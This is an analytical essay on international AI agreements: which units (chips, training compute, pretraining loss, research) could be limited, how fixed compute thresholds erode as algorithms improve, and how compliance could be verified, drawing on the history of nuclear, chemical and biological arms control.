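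| Uses | The harmful act | The general model behind it | A quick switch from a permitted use |

Chips are the most tangible of these, and Plan A starts with them. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Semafor reports that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo heads the research group. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in data centres that each side can audit. According to an estimate in Rodriguez and Cox's account of the plan, about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

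The most obvious way around a limit on AI chips is to use ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concludes that a government could not secretly enlist 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers. That is convincing at today's level of production. If output of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double, however, Plan A calls for considering tradable permits or a redesign of consumer chips to make them useless for training.

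A limit on data centres restricts how many chips may work together in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a very low limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so if 40 per cent of that goes into useful work, 16 of them need about five years to reach 10^24 but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit would therefore help enforce the ban but do little to enforce the approval rule.

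Training compute is convenient to limit because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before a run begins. But it measures an input rather than what the model can do. A cap on training compute doesn't limit the compute a finished model uses while answering, which increases when the model reasons for longer. A developer can also start from an existing model, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An agreement would have to say whether the compute that went into the earlier model counts. If that compute doesn't count, a state could reach a forbidden capability through a series of permitted runs.

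A limit on measured capabilities would come closer to targeting what people fear. Finke suggests that an agreement might prohibit AI systems that can replicate themselves, do a large share of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. Such a limit would not go out of date when algorithms improve, but it would need tests that stay reliable even when a developer wants to pass them. Finke acknowledges that nobody has specified such tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder for the abilities that matter most to AI research.

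OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a compromise in November 2026. Developers would measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training but before reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Each would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss figures, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

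His figures show the main drawback of a limit on loss, which is that capabilities can rise while loss barely changes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So a limit on loss alone would have missed most of what OpenAI achieved in that period. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. This closely resembles the launcher problem, with pretraining in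 place of the silo and reinforcement learning in place of the extra warheads.

Research activity is harder to define than any of the physical units. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They note that the simplest robust definition would include everything an AI company does. Under their narrower definition, some safety and product work is exempt, but doubtful cases count as capabilities research. The definition also mostly leaves out work that needs little compute. That seems reasonable for current methods, which researchers have to test in large experiments, but it would miss an important idea that took little compute to develop.

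Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to think that limiting this compute would work. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. With the same labour, halving R slows progress by about 27 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth slows it by about 65 per cent. The exponents are rough, but the effect would be larger still if the limit also covered the compute that runs AI researchers.

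Limits on use, such as a rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons, require the least of states, but they do not restrict the general-purpose model itself.

### Telling the forbidden from the permitted

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a way to compare these units by two properties. They define distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration as how deeply a technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look harder to detect cheating, and if integration is also high, they learn more that is unrelated to the agreement. Cooperation is least likely in this case, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating reveal more than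 a state can accept.

Long-range missiles are easier to limit by agreement than centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An intercontinental missile in a silo has no civilian purpose, even if its technology overlaps with that of space rockets, and an inspector at a missile base sees little of the wider economy. A centrifuge can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and nobody can tell which from outside the building. But enrichment takes place at a small number of specialised plants, and a state can open those without exposing much else, which is partly why intrusive nuclear inspections have been possible.

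Like centrifuges, AI chips can be put to both permitted and forbidden uses, but they lack the centrifuge's isolation. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night, and they process the data of banks, hospitals and possibly armed forces. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, this combination is the worst one for arms control.

How easily inspectors can tell permitted training from forbidden training depends partly on where the drafters draw the line. If an agreement permits training for medical research but forbids it for general models, inspectors have to understand what each run is for. If it forbids any large cluster outside a monitored site, they only have to find undeclared clusters. The second rule is much easier to check, but it also restricts many people who have no interest in building a dangerous model.

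The INF Treaty made this trade. It covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so nobody had to establish which kind of warhead a missile carried, but each side gave up conventional missiles it might have wanted. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) uses the treaty as a case study for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. He worries that rivals will misread each other's intentions because a civilian model can easily acquire a military use. His proposals include red lines for military competition, more information sharing and limits on particular weapon platforms. Platform limits apply to the machine rather than the model controlling it, which is a sensible way to avoid the distinguishability problem for AI in weapons.

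### Why chips are not uranium

Many proposals would control the supply of advanced chips by borrowing the logic of controls on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Hatz describes several, including O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. The comparison is attractive because chips and fissile material are both scarce physical inputs that are hard to make.

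Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium deposits, while only a few companies can make leading AI chips. Highly enriched uranium also stays usable for generations, but a stock of chips becomes outdated within a few years, so a state cut off from new supplies soon falls behind.

Uranium's enrichment level is physical evidence of its purpose. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent, and an instrument can measure the difference. A chip holds no comparable record of whether it has been used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency also has a stable threshold, based on physics, and treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability changes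 as algorithms improve.

Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are machines that do work, and the total depends on how many run and for how long. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes very roughly 5,000 units of separative work. If a state starts with reactor fuel, most of that work is already done, much as a developer who starts with another company's published model can skip most of the training. The comparison fails over time because better algorithms have very quickly reduced the number of operations a capability requires, whereas better centrifuges work faster but don't reduce the separative work required.

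### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 operations, because governments believe that a model just above that size would be dangerous. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year. The compute needed for that capability after t years is then

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

The compute needed to reach the feared capability falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two, which is less than 3 per cent of what the cap permits. A developer could then reach that capability while complying with the cap, and inspectors might never find a violation.

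The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on the assumption that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute with the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

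where b represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the effect of extra compute, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a generation share the same training method. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

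This estimate is uncertain. The three LLaMA generations give very different values of k, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold, and adds that the computing power a dollar can buy grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. How long the threshold lasts depends heavily on which figure is right.

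| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Some of the gains may also not carry over to smaller training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large runs far more than small ones. If so, a developer well below the cap would benefit less than the table implies, and the threshold would last longer. Ho and colleagues assume that the gain is the same at every scale because they lack the data to test whether it varies.

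Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's report on Kaplan's post. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss quite capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the advice doesn't look self-serving. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress.

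The disclosure set off an argument about international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for proposals that depend on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms, on the reasoning that only monitored clusters are large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, and that Anthropic's strongest ones may well have used more compute. Nesov is right that the figure that matters is the compute behind the most dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic has not published. Even so, his point would only mean that a compute limit stays useful for longer.

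A compute cap would still slow AI progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed constant. A hard cap might therefore cut the rate of progress by a little under half, which would pace AI development rather than pause it. Finke accepts this about his own proposal, and expects AI to keep improving even under a cap lower than the compute developers commonly use.

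One response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. This works for a while, but the limit soon covers smaller companies, then universities, and perhaps eventually individuals. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 2 × 10^21 after six years, which a single H100 could perform in two months. The extrapolation is crude, and the gains may well slow before then. But Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with the slower threefold rate, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor consumer computers.

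Their alternative is to ban research that makes general AI models more capable or that undermines the agreement's checks, while leaving room for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They point out that progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. They think the ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

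That last argument is becoming weaker. If AI systems do more of the research, a headcount of human experts becomes a worse measure of how fast the research is going. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. A limit on research could use both figures, although at present they come from the companies it would bind. A research ban would also forbid people to work on and publish ideas, which limits on missiles never did. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it necessary. If the aim is to stop progress for decades, they are probably right on their assumptions, because a limit on compute alone cannot do it.

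### Three designs

Scher and colleagues, the AI Futures Project, and Finke have each described a possible agreement in some detail. The table's summary of Plan A comes mainly from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how long a pause could hold.

| | Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Finke's compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training compute, unmonitored chips, and research towards superintelligence | Where chips are and what they do, and then frontier development itself | Training compute |
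| At what level | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval needed above 10^22 | A pause once AI matches top human experts, in 2035 | No fixed figure; the cap rises in steps |
| How it ends | When safety conditions are met, possibly after decades | Development restarts in 2040 | After five years, unless the parties agree on conditions for raising the cap or extend it by two years |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use less compute than some existing models required. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones with that much compute. The low limit provides a margin of safety, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires and algorithms may improve before the agreement takes effect. The ban would stay until, among other conditions, researchers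 had a record of several years of solving alignment problems, which concern getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The proposal's obvious weakness is political, and Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the will for such an agreement.

Plan A would begin with a deal in 2029 and let development continue for six years before a pause. During those years it would try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement came from larger training runs. This reverses the usual approach of capping compute, and it would leave most progress in a form that inspectors can see. The pause depends on a judgement that AI has reached the level of top human experts, so Plan A runs into the measurement problem when the stakes are highest.

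Plan A also leaves much of what it would forbid to later bargaining. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that governments would ban whatever practices most nations think unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". On this reading, Plan A creates a channel for pressure but not much of an agreement. The more sympathetic *total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that governments that can see each other's research could learn which practices are frightening and then stop them. What happened with launchers gives some reason not to fix every limit in advance. But a state that signs up without knowing what it will have to give up is taking a large risk, and both governments are likely to want more of the limits settled before they open their data centres.

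Finke's design requires the least. An organisation set up at the start would spend the five years working out the conditions for raising the cap, including preparations for rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. Finke prefers this to fixing the conditions at the outset because experts do not yet agree on them. Five years is a normal term for a treaty, but it is a very long time to leave a compute cap unchanged while efficiency improves. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a run at the cap after five years would be equivalent to using nearly 8,000 times as much compute at today's efficiency. With threefold annual gains, the factor would still be 243.

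Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the agreement's thresholds while it is in force, and any agreement based on compute would need a similar provision. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lists the most dangerous chemicals in an annex that members can amend without renegotiating the treaty. Members first amended the annex after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and the change took effect 27 months later, in June 2020. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall more than fiftyfold in that time.

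## How compliance could be checked

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. No method detects every violation, so a government has to decide how much undetected cheating it can accept. The United States faced this decision during the START negotiations. In June 1989, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft attached a staff paper on the subject to his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1989) for President George H. W. Bush.

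At the time, Washington held that it had to be able to detect virtually any Soviet cheating. Scowcroft's staff thought that some American proposals could never meet that standard, no matter how much the country spent or how intrusive the inspections were. Under their alternative, the United States only had to be able to "discover militarily significant cheating in time to take appropriate responses". Applying this standard means asking what inspectors and instruments can observe, whether a violation would matter, and whether anyone would find it in time to respond.

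In the staff paper's example, a violation of 500 extra weapons would probably change little if each side has 10,000, but could upset the balance if each has 1,000. Deeper cuts therefore need better verification, and a very low limit on training compute would need it too.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has judged treaties "effectively verifiable" on much the same basis. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on a 1979 treaty that the Senate never ratified, added deterrence. The chance of timely discovery only has to be high enough to put a state off a significant violation. How high that is depends on the stakes. Suppose that cheating is worth G to a state that gets away with it, that discovery costs the state L, and that p is the probability of discovery. A state that weighs only these things will comply when

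p × L > (1 − p) × G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose by being caught, a probability of detection just above one half is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the probability has to exceed 90 per cent. A few dozen hidden missiles were never worth that much to a superpower with thousands, but a decisive lead in AI might be. Verification methods that were good enough for missiles may therefore not be good enough for AI, even if they detect cheating equally well.

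### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections were necessary because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

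The United States first based the number of inspections it wanted on scientific estimates. Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation at the Geneva talks, explained the reasoning in a letter, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Washington wanted one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 of these a year on their territory, which meant twelve inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so Washington would have asked for up to twenty. By late 1962 the instruments had improved, and Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the number should be nearer eight to ten. Kuznetsov offered two or three and said that discussing the scientific evidence would only prolong the talks. A few months later he claimed that Dean had agreed to three, which Dean denied.

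Dean also thought that three inspections would in practice amount to one. The United States could never risk having none left, and after it used one there would be a great debate over whether it could use the other two.

A simple model shows why science could not settle how many inspections a test ban needed. Suppose that 60 unidentified events occur in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and recognise any test they visit. Their chance of catching at least one test is 23 per cent with three inspections, 47 per cent with seven and 69 per cent with twelve. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But the chance rises smoothly with the number of inspections, so there is no threshold at which a ban becomes safe.

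Whether a violation would have mattered was just as uncertain. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the American view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A treaty needed many inspections if such small tests could decide the arms race, but few if they were nearly useless. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about the number, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* in the State Department's documentary series.

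In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly proposed spreading about 30 inspections over seven years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, noted that this was a little over four a year, only one more than the Soviet offer of three, and said Khrushchev had hinted he might withdraw even that offer. The treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. According to the foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, disputes like this often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. This seems true of at least some of the people who argued over whether there should be three or seven inspections a year.

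### Inspectors at missile bases and factories

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union accepted far more inspection than the Kennedy administration had asked for. The official history of OSIA, the American agency that ran inspections under the INF Treaty, describes five kinds of inspection. Baseline inspections checked each side's initial list of missiles and sites. Elimination inspections watched the destruction of the missiles, and closeout inspections confirmed that a site had stopped working with them. Short-notice inspections checked whether anything had come back. Continuous inspections, the fifth kind, were the most intrusive. For two decades, under the INF Treaty and then START I, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did a similar job in Utah. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify*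 (2026) uses this as its model for AI, because the treaty held without requiring either side to trust the other.

START I applied the same approach to the long-range missiles that each side valued most. Satellites and other national intelligence supplied most of the information. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, and shared the unencrypted signals that their missiles sent back during test flights. Inspectors checked samples of the data on site. Combining these sources made cheating harder to hide, because a missile left off the declared list could still appear in a satellite image, or inspectors could find it at a base.

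Negotiators also wrote limits to be easier to check. Nobody could reliably tell how many cruise missiles a bomber was carrying, and the load could change quickly. The United States therefore proposed to count every bomber equipped for such missiles as ten warheads, whatever it carried. Mobile missiles were a harder case. They were valuable because an attacker could not find them, but this also made them difficult to count. Scowcroft's staff reported that some officials wanted to allow mobile missiles with one warhead and ban those with several, because each hidden missile of the second kind could add ten warheads. A single-warhead missile was just as hard to find, but failing to count one would have mattered less.

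In 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported less than high confidence in the monitoring of some items under START I, but the Senate still approved the treaty as effectively verifiable because the military risk was low. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* had made the same case earlier, arguing that each side would keep so many weapons that only large-scale cheating could matter, and that such cheating would be easy to spot. This argument depended on big arsenals, so it would not work for a ban, or for a technology in which one hidden project could matter as much as a thousand hidden missiles.

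Verification can also succeed without saving a treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so it was American intelligence that found the missile. Russia denied the violation and kept the missile, and the treaty collapsed five years later. Under New START, verification broke down first. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but both countries said they would keep observing the numerical limits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss of inspections made it harder to confirm that they did.

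### Accounting for nuclear material

Inspectors under the INF and START treaties checked the weapons of a rival state, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material inside a country stays civilian. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes people who apply the nuclear analogy to AI for often moving freely between the two. The distinction matters because an AI agreement would probably need both kinds of checking, with two rivals checking each other and inspectors checking what thousands of ordinary commercial machines are doing.

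The agency's method is bookkeeping. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure samples, check the layout of each plant, and install cameras and seals. For each plant and period they then work out

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. A large plant might process 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the books can be off by 80 kilograms even if nothing was stolen. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so 80 kilograms is enough for about ten. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

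The IAEA's stated aim is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, which covers all three questions from the START debate. Measurements and cameras determine what inspectors can observe. The 8-kilogram threshold defines how much missing material matters. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month for material ready for use in a weapon, and within a year for material that needs further enrichment. Few arms control systems have stated their standard so exactly, and nobody can yet give comparable figures for AI.

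The system failed badly in Iraq, where inspectors visited declared facilities throughout the 1980s while the government pursued a bomb at undeclared sites. The full extent of the programme emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then secured agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit more places and follow up suspicions more easily. Finding secret sites remains the hardest part of inspectors' work. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed the country's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors later confirmed the violations.

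### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members can share information voluntarily and consult one another about suspected violations. A state that is still suspicious can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union helped launch the convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company.

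Outsiders saw a sign of the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The scale of the programme became known only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, seventeen years after the convention was signed. By the standards of the START debate, the violation mattered a great deal, and other states confirmed it far too late.

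Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Their five case studies aren't enough to prove that, but it is a reasonable conclusion when a state could gain a lot by breaking the agreement.

It is less certain that inspections would have caught the Soviet programme, because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Negotiators later tried and failed to add inspections to the convention, partly because of concerns about commercial secrets. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed method for that reason. Data centres pose the same difficulty, though they are much larger than fermenters and use far more electricity.

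### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the record of three types of nuclear agreement. Non-proliferation treaties rely on declarations and the IAEA's accounts. Treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons relied at first on satellites, then also on data exchanges and inspections. Test bans rely on sensors, including an international network of about 300 stations that detect sound waves, tremors and particles from an explosion.

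Baker finds that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. Weaker versions failed, above all the IAEA's earlier system, which focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. In each of those cases, though, somebody discovered the secret programme or the state gave it up before it had a weapon.

The record shows that nuclear verification can work, but not how often it does. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under the strongest systems, and the systems detected all of them. A system that caught only 40 per cent of violations would still catch three out of three about one time in sixteen. The record also omits any violation that nobody discovered.

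Baker then considers an agreement covering AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms on the chips recording what they do. He compares each main difficulty with its nearest nuclear equivalent. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but his rough calculations put the direct cost at or below what states already accept for IAEA inspections. AI has no tradition of international inspection, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers opened their medium-range missile sites before their long-range ones.

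He concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could fall to levels that states have managed before, if researchers and governments prepare. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete system with enough authority to expand quickly once they wanted it to.

Baker's argument is persuasive for each difficulty taken alone. But it requires only that some nuclear system coped with each one, and no nuclear system had to cope with all of them at once. Baker concedes that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI, because they treat AI security as a fairly low priority. That may have changed since 2023, though governments that worry more about AI may also value it more.

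### Checking chips, buildings and workloads

Two later reports turn this general case into a list of methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), says inspectors must confirm both that declared uses of large amounts of compute are what the owner claims and that there are no undeclared uses. The IAEA learned in Iraq how important the second task is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, covers similar methods and puts more weight on physical access. The table combines the two reports' assessments.

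| Method | What it detects | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Missing chips, or chips nobody declared | Usable now, if states allow entry |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that have moved | Needs better security on the chips |
| Repeating samples of declared work | False records of what a chip did | Needs data centres that both sides trust, and further research |
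| Devices that tap the network between chips | Training that differs from the declared work | Needs design and testing; one version might take under two years |
| Power meters and similar sensors | More computing than the owner declared | Needs research and new equipment |
| Limits on a group's outside connections | Hardware set up for training across many groups | Needs small changes to existing technology |
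| Security features inside chips | What programs a chip has run | Basic versions exist, but not secure enough to use against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and projects | In use already, with uncertain results |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching the country for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could register new chips at the factory. Owners would declare the chips they already have, and inspectors would visit, count them, and leave cameras to show that none had been removed. Location signals could later replace some of these visits. A chip would answer a coded message from a nearby server, and the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so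 a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. This estimate is too crude to identify a building, but it can show that a chip registered in California has not moved to China.

Inspectors also need a way to check workloads, because counting chips doesn't reveal what the chips compute. In one method, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data and code used in each interval. Inspectors pick some intervals at random and repeat the computation in a data centre that both sides trust. If they get the same weights, the record for that interval is probably true. If a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 50 of them, repeating 60 gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one lie and uses 6 per cent of the run's compute.

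Inspectors can then add up the computing they have confirmed and see how much is unaccounted for. At a site with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, accounting for 95 per cent of the work over 90 days would leave about 1.6 × 10^24 operations unexplained. This is too little for a run of 10^26 operations but more than the limit of 10^24 in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Across a country with a million such chips, the same 5 per cent would come to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for such a run. As at the plutonium plant, a small percentage of a very large total can be significant.

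Another approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires groups to exchange enormous amounts of data. Inspectors would only need to examine the cables and equipment, not anyone's code.

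Methods that rely on people need the least new technology. Any of the many people working on a large AI project could report a violation, as Pasechnik did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. But the programmes' success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and a state determined to cheat would choose those people carefully.

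Most of the methods in these reports were not ready at publication. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority would need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they think states could get around the chip and sensor methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their optimism is about methods that governments would still have to build, so an agreement made next year would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

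### The size of a hidden site

All of these methods become harder to rely on as the site that inspectors must find gets smaller. The number of chips needed for a training run is

chips = total operations / (useful operations per second × seconds)

A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) needs about 32,000 chips if each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability to a sixth within a year, about 5,400 chips would then be enough.

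| | Chips for a 90-day run | Approximate power | Share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32,000 | 42 megawatts | 3.2 per cent |
| After one year | 5,400 | 7 megawatts | 0.5 per cent |
| After two years, at the same rate | 900 | 1.2 megawatts | 0.1 per cent |

After one year the site draws only about as much power as a large factory, and a country has many large factories. Chip accounts accurate to 1 per cent would reveal the loss of enough chips to equip the first site, but not the smaller number needed for the second. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips, because several could share one run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, a dangerous run could fall below that scale within about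 two years.

Inspectors might also have less time to detect a run. If a state had hidden all 32,000 chips, a year later it could finish the smaller run in 15 days instead of 90, and inspectors who visited every month could miss it.

The shrinking site matters most if the danger is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help terrorists make a weapon, or a system that nobody could control. If the danger is instead that a cheating state pulls ahead of a rival, the hidden run has to beat what the rival may do openly. Under a fixed cap of 10^26, the rival's permitted runs benefit from the same published algorithms, so the cheater still needs more than 32,000 chips to train a larger model in 90 days. The cheater does better only if it has better algorithms than its rival or if the cap is very low. Under a ban above 10^24, a secret run of 10^25 would use ten times the permitted compute but need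 only about 3,200 chips. As with the 500 extra weapons, a lower limit removes more danger if everyone complies but makes small violations more valuable.

### The claim that AI cannot be verified

An agreement can work without detecting every training run if the risk of being caught is high enough to deter significant violations. Large runs still need chips, electricity and people, all of which leave evidence. This is the best reply to sceptics, including Dodge and Hochberg, who think that verification is impossible for AI.

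Several imperfect methods together can also catch more violations than any one of them alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers: features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. If their failures were independent, the probability that at least one would catch it is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 per cent. But they may well fail together. If chips were never registered or fitted with verification features, and nobody has installed taps or sensors at the site, only the last three layers remain, and the probability falls to about 66 per cent. This is why finding undeclared chips matters more than perfecting the checks on declared ones.

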